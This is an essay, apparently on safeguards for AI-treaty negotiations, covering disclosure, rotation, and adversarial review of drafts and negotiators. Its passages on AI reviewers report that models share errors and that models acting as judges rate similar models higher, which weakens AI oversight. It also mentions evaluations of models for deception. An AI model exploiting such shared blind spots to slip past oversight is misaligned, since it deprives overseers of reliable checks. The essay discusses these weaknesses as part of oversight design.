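Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, has represented the United States in talks on Gaza, Ukraine and Iran while running an investment firm, Affinity Partners. In an April letter, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited filings that put the firm's assets at about $6.16 billion, some 99% of it from foreign investors. Its investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to CREW. These governments have strong interests in how conflicts in the Middle East end.

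During Trump's first term, Kushner and his wife, Ivanka Trump, were White House employees, and Kushner filed financial disclosures. According to CREW, these show that the couple together earned between $172 million and $640 million in outside income over those years. The range is wide because officials report amounts in broad bands.

Jared Kushner started Trump's second term as an unpaid volunteer. On 19 February 2026 Trump announced Kushner's appointment as Special Envoy for Peace, and CREW said the next day that he would probably have to file a disclosure report. CREW's *White House must reveal and resolve Jared Kushner's financial conflicts of interest* pointed out that the announcement gave him the same role as Steve Witkoff, who had filed a report publicly. Kushner had still not filed by October. The White House maintains that he is a private citizen, and PBS reported that volunteers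 are exempt from the usual disclosure laws.

CREW sued on 14 October, asking a federal judge in Washington to stop Kushner from acting as an envoy and to make him file a financial disclosure. It argues that the Constitution requires Senate approval for anyone who holds a continuing government position with significant authority, and that ethics law requires such people to disclose their finances even if they are unpaid.

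Kushner's lawyer, Chad Mizelle, called the suit meritless and said CREW had no standing to bring it, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog group seeks to block Jared Kushner from serving* (2026). Mizelle also said outside counsel and government ethics lawyers had reviewed the arrangements and found that they met the applicable requirements. A White House spokeswoman said Kushner's business had nothing to do with his diplomacy. Kushner has described such conflicts as "experience and trusted relationships", and said the October 2025 deal to free Israeli hostages would not have happened without them.

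No ruling had been reported by early December. On 30 October, House Democrats demanded that Kushner withdraw from the talks on Russia and Iran and disclose his foreign accounts (House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Jared Kushner Recuse from U.S. Envoy Role* (2026)). On 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told him to preserve his records for an investigation in the next Congress.

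Kushner may be right that his connections helped, but he could use them and still disclose his finances. The assurance that he meets the "applicable" requirements does not resolve the dispute over which requirements apply to a volunteer. If the White House is right about the law, a president can exempt a chief negotiator from public disclosure by not making the person an employee.

Winning the case might change little. The public already knows that Gulf governments invest in Affinity, and a disclosure form would add detail without requiring Kushner to give up either role. Witkoff's filings did not end the dispute over his family's gains from the Emirati investment in World Liberty. In March, Democrats cited a New York Times report that Kushner was trying to raise at least $5 billion more for Affinity. The firm told PBS that it had held early talks with its main investor but did not intend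 to take new capital while Kushner was volunteering. Keeping to that plan would remove one source of conflict, but the plan is voluntary and does not cover the billions Affinity already manages.

### Ambition, ideology and loyalty

A financial disclosure form would not show Kushner's loyalty to his father-in-law, though everyone knows about the relationship. It would not have shown Bunau-Varilla's obsession with the canal or his concern for the honour of France either. Ambition, ideology, loyalty and the hope of a place in history can all influence a negotiator who has no money at stake.

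Negotiators can declare some of the facts behind these motives, such as family ties, party posts, past campaigns for or against a treaty, plans to run for office, book contracts, and applications for jobs that the agreement would create. Other people can check most of these facts, but they cannot check a statement about the motive itself. A form that asked negotiators whether they hoped to become famous could put honest ones at a disadvantage, because dishonest ones could answer no. Many people also misjudge their own motives. Cain cites research suggesting that conflicts of interest usually distort advice unintentionally.

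A sincere declaration can even make biased advice more persuasive. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found that 71% of men with prostate cancer had surgery after a surgeon admitted to a professional bias towards it, compared with 26% of those who heard no such admission. Surgeons who mentioned their bias may have differed in other ways, but a randomised experiment with videos of an actor also found an effect, though a much smaller one (74% against 65%). Participants seem to have taken the admission as a sign of expertise. A negotiator who admits to a lifelong passion for arms control might gain trust in the same way.

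A delegate's ideology is a conflict of interest only when it leads the delegate to depart from the mandate. If voters elect a government because it promises a strict AI treaty, they will want a delegate who believes in one. To check for a conflict, principals should compare the delegate's public record with the mandate's terms. Requiring delegates to declare their beliefs would be risky, because a government could use the declarations to exclude dissenters.

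The hope of a place in history is harder to deal with, because almost every negotiator gets more credit for signing an agreement than for walking away. If every member of a delegation declared this hope, the principals would learn nothing about whom to trust, and replacing one member would not help. The principals would do better to assume that any delegation leans towards signing, and to take advice on whether to sign from people who would get no credit for the deal.

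## Rotation of negotiators

Rotation means replacing negotiators according to a rule, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. Unlike disclosure, it doesn't require anyone to discover what a negotiator wants. It limits the time a negotiator has to build a private relationship with the other side. Diplomats call one result of such relationships "clientitis", in which they come to sympathise more with their host country than with their own government. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, quote a former American diplomat in New Delhi who recalled the US ambassadors to India and Pakistan sending Washington very different accounts of South Asia, each apparently determined to demolish the other's arguments.

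### Why rotation can end a corrupt exchange

Suppose an outsider pays a negotiator 10 in each round of talks, and the negotiator then returns a favour that costs them the equivalent of 5 in effort and risk. The negotiator could keep the money and do nothing, which would save 5 once. But the outsider would then stop paying, and the negotiator would lose a profit of 5 in every later round. Neither can take the other to court, so the exchange lasts only while the future profits are worth more than the one-off saving.

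More generally, let the payment be *b*, the cost of the favour *c*, and the weight the negotiator gives the next round relative to this one *d*. Cheating saves *c* in this round. Continuing brings *b* − *c* in every later round, worth *d*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. The negotiator keeps returning favours if that total is at least *c*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the principals replace the negotiator with probability *r* after each round, future payments become less valuable because the negotiator may not be there to collect them. The weight on the next round falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *r*). If *d* is 0.95, a favour that costs half the payment remains worthwhile until *r* exceeds 47%, while one that costs nine tenths of it stops being worthwhile once *r* exceeds 5%.

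The outsider can respond by paying more. The smallest payment that keeps the exchange going is *c*/(*d*(1 − *r*)). For a favour costing 9, it is about 9.5 without rotation, 11.8 if *r* is 20% and 18.9 if *r* is 50%. Rotation therefore makes bribery more expensive. This may stop small corrupt favours, but a company with billions at stake in a treaty could easily pay double.

The calculation assumes that both sides expect many similar rounds, that the payment comes before the favour and that the outsider never forgives a refusal. But an outsider may need only one favour from a treaty negotiator. Bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member have no further dealings after the vote (Abbink, 1999, *Staff Rotation*). The outsider may also pay later, with a job, in which case rotation only makes the payment come sooner.

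Another assumption is that a new negotiator does not inherit their predecessor's arrangement with the outsider. If the members of a delegation pool their bribes and keep paying a share to those who leave, the outsider is in effect bribing the whole delegation, so replacing one person changes little. A departing negotiator could also sell the outsider an introduction to their successor.

Rotation also gives the outsider more people to try to capture. If each person has the earlier 20% chance of being captured, replacing one ten-year negotiator with five who serve two years each raises the risk of at least one capture from 20% to 67%. However, each captured negotiator serves for two years instead of ten. Rotation therefore helps if the outsider needs favours year after year, but does harm if a single irreversible clause is enough.

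The same formula applies to honest trust. Suppose an envoy privately warns a foreign colleague about accidents at AI laboratories before the news becomes public. The warnings are worth *b* to the colleague, who gives up *c* by not using them to embarrass the envoy's government. This arrangement lasts only if *d*(1 − *r*) is at least *c*/*b*, so rotation that ends a corrupt exchange will also end an honest one with the same *c*/*b*. Corrupt favours may have a higher ratio because they carry a risk of prison. If the ratio were 0.9 for the corrupt exchange and 0.5 for the honest one, a 20% probability of replacement would end only the corrupt one, at least until the outsider raised the payment. Governments can also write down honest arrangements and hand them to a successor.

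### Bribery experiments

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink tested the idea the following year with students at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer up to 9 tokens to a student playing an official. If the official accepted, he or she received three times the amount, but there was a 0.3% chance that both would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. The official then chose between an honest option that gave each of them 36 tokens and a harmful one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the other 16 participants.

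Abbink randomly re-paired firms and officials every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which the pairs never changed. The average bribe offer fell by 44%, from 2.93 tokens to 1.65. Harmful decisions fell by two thirds, from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. In theory, corruption should have disappeared, since nobody could recognise or reward a previous partner, but some people returned favours anyway.

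Whether rotation discourages firms from offering bribes may depend on the country. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners kept changing. German participants playing firms seem to have expected this, because they offered bribes less often and in smaller amounts. Among Chinese participants, rotation had no significant effect on offers. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020) describes an experiment in which rotation also did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

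These experiments all support the basic mechanism, but they test rotation after every meeting, which no government could do. The participants also had nothing to learn about one another or the subject, so the experiments could not measure how much knowledge is lost when a negotiator is replaced.

### Reporting bad news before a successor does

Rotation can also make people more honest with their employer. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 corporate borrowers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk of not repaying from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who reported trouble therefore cast doubt on their own earlier judgement. The bank recommended moving officers to different borrowers after three years.

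Loan officers' ratings of a firm became more optimistic and less accurate during their first two years with it. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when officers expected to hand the firm over, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same change appeared among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it.

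The officers' careers help explain why. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but bad news exposed by a successor hurt their careers two to four times as much. New officers could report problems in their first six months without harming their careers. However, rotation did not change how the oldest quarter of officers reported, and they had less reason to worry about their reputations. Governments often choose senior people near the end of their careers to lead major negotiations, so the prospect of a successor exposing problems may do little to discipline them.

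*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found the opposite effect on lending at a state-owned bank in India. The bank also moved its officers after about three years, but they lent to farmers who kept no accounts, and each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months. If a loan failed after a handover, managers could not tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower badly or the new one had neglected to collect. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

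Even at the Indian bank, officers nearing the end of their term were less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before, because a successor could look up the default. The two studies suggest that rotation improves work if a successor can check it and harms it otherwise. A new negotiator can compare a draft with the mandate, but will find it much harder to check whether their predecessor pressed the other side hard enough or judged correctly that an offer was final.

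Auditing provides more evidence on rotation, because the companies that auditors examine also pay them. In the European Union, listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firms after ten years, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). They can extend this to 20 years by inviting competing bids, or to 24 if two firms share the audit. The partner in charge of the audit must change after at most seven years in the EU and five in the United States.

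The results are mixed. In China, *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) found that auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the successor's first year. The sample covered 6,341 company-years, according to CUHK Business School. The pattern resembles the one in Argentina, with the departing partner correcting problems before someone else looks. But two American studies, summarised by CPA Practice Advisor (2020), found no significant decline in quality over a partner's five years and little or no benefit from a new partner. One found some evidence that audits got worse after a change, perhaps because the new partner knew less about the client. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites an Italian study in which only changes of partner improved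 audits, and a South African one in which only changes of firm affected what auditors disclosed.

A rotation rule also has to specify whether people can return. Chinese audit partners can return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that a return was more likely when the replacement had recently made larger corrections to the client's accounts, possibly because some companies wanted a more lenient auditor back. A negotiator who expects to return also has a reason to maintain a private relationship in the meantime.

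### The cost of changing ambassadors

Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, measured the effects of replacing US ambassadors. Because a government may withdraw its ambassador over a growing dispute, Malis used the State Department's custom of three-year terms to separate the effects of the replacement from those of the dispute. An ambassador who arrived three years ago is likely to be replaced this year, however well the two countries are getting on.

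By this method, a change of ambassador raised the chance of a new militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force short of war) with that country by 2.2 percentage points in the same year, compared with a risk of about 1% in years without a change. US exports to the country also fell by about 10%. Ordinary regressions gave smaller effects, 0.9 points for disputes and 2.3% for exports, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

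One of Malis's examples is a dispute over salmon fishing off the Pacific coast. In 1994 Canada threatened to obstruct American ships, and the US ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to limit the American catch. Blanchard left in the spring of 1996, and the post stayed empty into the following year. In May 1997 the Canadian coast guard began seizing American fishing boats. Blanchard had never secured a permanent settlement, so the peace had depended heavily on his attention.

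Much of this harm may come from the gap between ambassadors, which typically lasts about 100 days, rather than from the change itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered about 30 career ambassadors home without naming replacements, according to the American Academy of Diplomacy's *Academy Condemns Sudden Large-Scale Ambassadorial Removal* (2025). Ballotpedia reported that the number of vacant posts was historically high by mid-2026. A treaty delegation can avoid such gaps if the successor is appointed early and works alongside the outgoing negotiator for some weeks. However, this overlap also gives a corrupt negotiator time to pass a corrupt arrangement on to the successor.

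### Fixed terms, staggered terms, lotteries and rotating chairs

A **fixed term** gives everyone the same known end date, but this doesn't stop bribery in practice. Abbink's fixed pairs knew they would play exactly 30 rounds and still exchanged plenty of bribes. In theory, a known end date should prevent bribery completely. A negotiator in the last round has nothing more to gain from the outsider and will keep the money without returning the favour, so the outsider, foreseeing this, doesn't pay. That makes the second-to-last round effectively the last, and the same logic extends back to the first round, but people don't reason this way in practice.

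A known end date for a negotiator's term also encourages rushed deals. A negotiator who leaves in June can sign vague wording on inspections in May and take the credit, while a successor deals with the consequences. The counterpart, who knows the date, can stall until the negotiator is desperate to finish. Principals could forbid signature in the final weeks of a term, but this may only make the rush happen earlier. Replacing negotiators at unpredictable times avoids the deadline, but it makes planning harder and gives a government an excuse to remove someone for being too honest.

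**Staggered terms** replace part of a delegation at a time. Suppose five negotiators decide by majority and each serves five years. If all five start together, an outsider who captures three of them at the start controls the delegation for five years. If one seat changes every year, capturing three gives control for at most three years, because one of them must leave by then. Staggering also means that some members always remember the earlier talks. But those members will train the newcomers, so a captured majority can recruit its replacements into the same corrupt arrangement.

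**Random assignment** makes it harder for an outsider to know whom to capture. If the outsider knows the five negotiators in advance, capturing three is enough. If the principals draw five names from a pool of 20 just before the talks, an outsider who has captured four of the 20 has a 3.2% chance of controlling a majority, and would need to capture ten to have an even chance. The protection fades after the draw, because the outsider can then target the five who were chosen. A lottery therefore suits short tasks, such as checking a draft or inspecting a data centre, better than months of bargaining.

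A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning inspectors by lottery. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. They report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that this made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Because the researchers made these changes at the same time, the improvement can't all be attributed to the lottery.

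Someone also has to run the lottery honestly. At Madagascar's main port, customs rules required shipments to be assigned to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendar and colleagues, 2023) found that some shipments went to particular inspectors far more often than random assignment would produce. When a third party took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation soon appeared.

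A **rotating chair** passes control of the agenda from one party to another. The presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws, changes country every six months. Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027. With 27 members, each country waits more than thirteen years for its next turn, so none can control the agenda for long. To limit disruption from these changes, each group of three successive presidencies agrees on a joint 18-month programme.

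A country that holds the EU Council presidency for six months can still influence individual decisions. In *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, Robert Thomson (2008) found that laws tended to be closer to the position of the country that held the presidency when the Council adopted them. A presidency can try to finish the files it cares about and leave the rest to the next country. The EU has also given up rotation where it most wanted continuity. Since 2009, a president with a two-and-a-half-year term has chaired summits of national leaders, and a foreign policy chief with a five-year term has chaired meetings of foreign ministers.

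### Those who stay

When the lead negotiators keep changing, newcomers have to rely on legal advisers, interpreters and secretariat staff to explain why each clause reads as it does. This gives these officials influence that nobody voted for. It also makes them better targets for an outsider seeking favours. In the model, *r* is zero for an official who never moves, so the outsider can sustain the same favour with a smaller payment than a rotating negotiator would require.

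Malis and Thrall studied US agreements with other countries between 1989 and 2016. They found that when a president was running for re-election and had less time for foreign policy, embassies with more staff and experience made greater use of their freedom to sign agreements. A new chief negotiator who is still learning the issues may likewise leave more to the staff. Rotating the staff as well would limit their influence, but then hardly anyone would remember the earlier talks. Good transcripts can make up for some of that loss, but not for what a negotiator learned about the other side's character.

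The other side might not rotate its negotiators at all. Andrei Gromyko was Soviet foreign minister from 1957 to 1985 and dealt with nine US secretaries of state. A negotiator who stays that long remembers old concessions and can test every newcomer for the same weaknesses. An AI system with lasting memory could have this advantage to a much greater degree.

Small countries keep diplomats in their posts longer to make up for their lack of power. Sabrina Arias, a political scientist, compiled data on how long United Nations ambassadors and their deputies served from 1946 to 2018. According to Lehigh University's *The Power of Persistence*, large countries usually replace their diplomats every two to four years, while some from small countries stay for decades. Arias found that when an experienced ambassador died unexpectedly, the country became less active in setting the UN's agenda. Diplomats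 were most effective when they served five to eight years, and their performance declined after that.

Talks on an AI treaty might finish within two or three years, so a rule that replaces negotiators every three years could have no effect or remove them just before the end. Replacing some of the delegation after each stage would make more sense, for example once the principals approve an outline. The new negotiators could then report what they find directly to the principals, before they share any blame for it.

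Banks use a less disruptive way to get a similar check. American regulators advise them to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year, so that someone else has to handle their business and may notice anything wrong. A government could do the same with its chief negotiator. A deputy with full access to the files would run the talks for two weeks, and the counterpart would have to deal with someone new. The government would still keep the negotiator's experience.

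## Adversarial review of the draft and of the negotiators

Adversarial reviewers deliberately look for mistakes in a draft, an inspection scheme or the delegation itself, whereas a new negotiator may come across a predecessor's mistake by chance.

### A working procedure

The principals should write the reviewers' charter before the talks begin, specifying what the reviewers will examine, when they will report and who can dismiss them. If a delegation writes the charter instead, it can exclude from review the clauses of the agreement it is least sure of.

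A small pilot at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows such terms in practice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for the research nonprofit to place staff inside the company for six weeks from early December 2026. They will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

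The principals then choose the reviewers. They could let supporters and opponents of the proposed agreement each nominate half of a pool, and draw the reviewers from it by lot. The delegation could object to a reviewer only by giving its reasons to an ethics office. In the pilot, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company with the final say could also use them as a pretext to reject its toughest critic.

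Reviewers need every draft and the raw records of the talks, because the final text omits the offers that negotiators turned down. They then read each clause the way a party that wants to cheat would. Suppose a treaty limits any single AI training run to 10²⁴ operations. A company could train a model to just under the limit, declare the run finished, and begin a "new" run from the same model. A reviewer who spots this would ask for a limit on the total computation used to train a model across all runs.

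Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many loopholes both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 loopholes and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the loopholes, which puts the total at about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. But the estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, because it leaves out the loopholes that neither team could see.

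Written findings should identify the clause, explain how someone could exploit it and suggest a fix. The delegation should not be able to sign until it has either changed the text or explained in writing why it won't. Reviewers should not be able to dictate the wording, because that would make them another small group with power over the agreement.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of releasing its gpt-oss models for anyone to download. Afterwards, in 2025, OpenAI published which recommendations it had applied and why, according to METR (2025). It also asked METR to delete a reference to a confidential draft, and METR did so without changing its conclusions.

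An organisation with no duty to answer its reviewers can set aside even a major finding. In 2002 the US military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers had some reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse other operations, but nobody had to explain how a real fleet would have survived the attack.

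Reviewers who disagree should be able to publish a dissent at the same time as the main report. Some details will have to stay secret, and someone outside the delegation should decide which. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn nothing about the internal models, which may be the most capable ones.

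### Testing the terms of the Iran nuclear deal

American negotiators tested some of the terms of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal before they accepted them. They wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, up from an estimated two or three months. Scientists at the US national laboratories calculated how quickly Iran could produce that much under different proposals. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the scientists sometimes used a secret replica of Iran's nuclear facilities in Tennessee, which included centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

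A rough version of the calculation shows why the number of centrifuges mattered. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge supplies about 0.9 units a year, so the 5,060 the deal allowed would need about thirteen months. A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten this, so the deal also capped the stock at 300 kilograms. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued that Iran might need only about seven months if it could quickly reinstall more advanced centrifuges from storage.

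The laboratories did this work while the terms could still change, so the negotiators could respond to a bad result by asking for fewer centrifuges. Congress reviewed the agreement only after the parties had concluded it in July, and could block the deal but not amend it. In September, 58 of 100 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than they needed.

The laboratories were not independent, because they belonged to the US government and Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary who oversaw them, was one of its lead negotiators. They also concentrated on how Iran might break the deal. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018. Reviewers of a future AI treaty should therefore also ask how their own side might abandon it.

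### Testing the inspections

A clear limit is of little use if inspectors can't tell whether a country is respecting it. From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played Torland, a fictional nuclear power, and British officials played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

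The partners also built an *information barrier*, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container but displays only a green or red light. The two countries designed it together because the host fears such a device will reveal secrets and the inspector fears the host has rigged it. In 2010 they held another exercise in Britain, this time with Norwegian inspectors.

Seals and cameras can show that the object in a container is the one that went in, but the exercises revealed that they can't show it was ever a real warhead, a gap that was easy to miss on paper. A host could pass every later check by substituting a dummy before the inspectors arrive. Because the partners were close allies, the exercises tested procedures better than they tested resistance to determined cheating.

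AI companies and outside evaluators have a similar problem, because the company wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested one of Google's smaller models inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer system. Both parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. A treaty could use the same method to let inspectors test a company's models. The inspectors would still need to know that the model they tested was the one the company really used, just as warhead inspectors need to know that a warhead is not a dummy.

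### Testing the negotiators

Prasad proposes to "red-team" negotiators and their institutions to find weaknesses that a review of the text can't reveal, such as a delegate who likes flattery or a whole ministry that relies on one adviser. He does not describe how to do it, but a test could work as follows.

Before the talks, a small team would collect what an outsider could learn about each delegate's career, debts, rivalries and ambitions. In rehearsals, actors playing the counterpart would use tactics such as praise, a hint of a future job, a supposed secret or a false deadline, varying them between delegates. The team would record whether each delegate reported the attempt and whether they conceded more than delegates who weren't targeted. To test the institutions, the team could put one misleading claim into a practice briefing and count how many departments repeated it without checking.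 If they all did, a single error in a real briefing might mislead every department at once.

No government appears to have described such a test of a treaty delegation, but governments and employers have tried parts of it. In the Abscam operation of 1978 to 1980, FBI agents who claimed to work for an Arab sheikh offered bribes to American politicians. Courts convicted one senator and six members of the House of Representatives, and appeal courts upheld the convictions, but critics accused the FBI of creating crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

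Many employers also send their staff simulated phishing emails and train those who click on the links. This training may achieve little. Researchers tested it on about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, and reported in 2025 that trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. Diplomats would have more at stake and be better prepared, but the result suggests using tests to change procedures rather than to retrain individuals. For example, if several delegates concede too much in private conversations, the principals could require delegates to attend every meeting in pairs.

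Such tests also create a new danger. Anyone with a file on a delegate's weaknesses could use it to manipulate them, and a government could use it to get rid of a stubborn delegate. Delegates should therefore agree to the test in advance and see their own results, and the team should destroy the personal files afterwards. The principals would receive only the findings about procedures, unless a delegate had accepted something like a bribe.

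### Assigned and sincere dissent

The simplest way to organise disagreement is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the proposal whatever they believe. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments on this method. The experiments typically gave some participants only an expert's recommendation and others the same recommendation with a critique of its assumptions. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of the result, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies also found benefits from *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic proposes a rival plan as well.

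Sincere dissent may work better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. This was true even when the advocate believed the assigned position, so playing a role seems to weaken dissent. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth's group, devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view.

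In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere opponent prompts other people to think for themselves, while nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. The two sets of results are compatible because Schwenk's summary mainly compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned criticism with real disagreement.

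These were short tasks, and the participants had no careers at stake. In De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. This may be because failing teams argue more, but it is still a reason to put critics in a separate body instead of asking a delegation's members to argue with each other for two years. The principals should staff that body with people who really doubt the agreement, and use a devil's advocate only if they can't find any.

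### Team B

Whoever recruits sincere critics can easily choose them for the conclusion they will reach. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let three outside teams challenge the agency's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. A board that advised the president on intelligence had pressed for the exercise because some of its members thought the estimates were too optimistic. Their complaint was reasonable, because the CIA had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s.

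The group that studied Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. No team argued that the CIA's estimates were too high.

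Several of Team B's claims turned out badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a way to detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested the navy might already have deployed one. Almost any evidence would have been consistent with that suggestion.

An internal CIA study in 1989 concluded that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently exaggerated how quickly Soviet forces were modernising. Team B had therefore pushed the agency further in the wrong direction. Team B's defenders say it was right to take Soviet military doctrine seriously, and the Soviet Union did prepare in detail for nuclear war. But a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

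Giving outsiders the same secret data as the official analysts was a good idea. The exercise would have been more useful if there had also been a team that expected a smaller threat, and if both teams had had to make dated predictions. An AI treaty likewise needs review teams with opposite biases, and the principals would learn most from a loophole that both teams reported.

### AI models as reviewers

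AI models could take over much of the search for loopholes. A model can check every cross-reference in a thousand-page treaty in minutes, and thousands of copies could each try a different way of cheating. Small countries would gain most, because they can't afford large legal teams.

Studies from 2025 found that AI models could help reviewers but missed most errors when working alone. In a randomised trial covering about 20,000 peer reviews at ICLR, a major AI conference, a model suggested improvements to some reviewers, and about 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews. In a test called SPOT, researchers gave models 83 scientific papers with known serious errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched the known ones. Models have improved so much since then that these percentages are a poor guide to what they can do in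 late 2026.

Shared mistakes may not disappear as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance with three wrong answers to choose from. More accurate models, even those from different companies, tended to share more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

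If two models miss the same loopholes, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate of how many loopholes remain will be too low. Reviewers can check for this by planting known flaws in a copy of the draft. If they plant 20 and three models each find the same 15, a fourth similar model will probably miss the other 5 too. Human lawyers and engineers should then concentrate on the kinds of flaw that the models missed.

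A model's maker may also have an interest in the result, since the treaty might restrict that company. Governments could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and countries, but models from different makers can still make the same mistakes.

### The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

Review bodies can also disappear when the parties no longer need them. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At first, OpenAI alone could declare that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025).

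In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what evidence they would see or whether either company could appeal.

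*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a 2024 news report that an earlier agreement had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. If that definition still applied, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting as much as in computer science. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they published neither.

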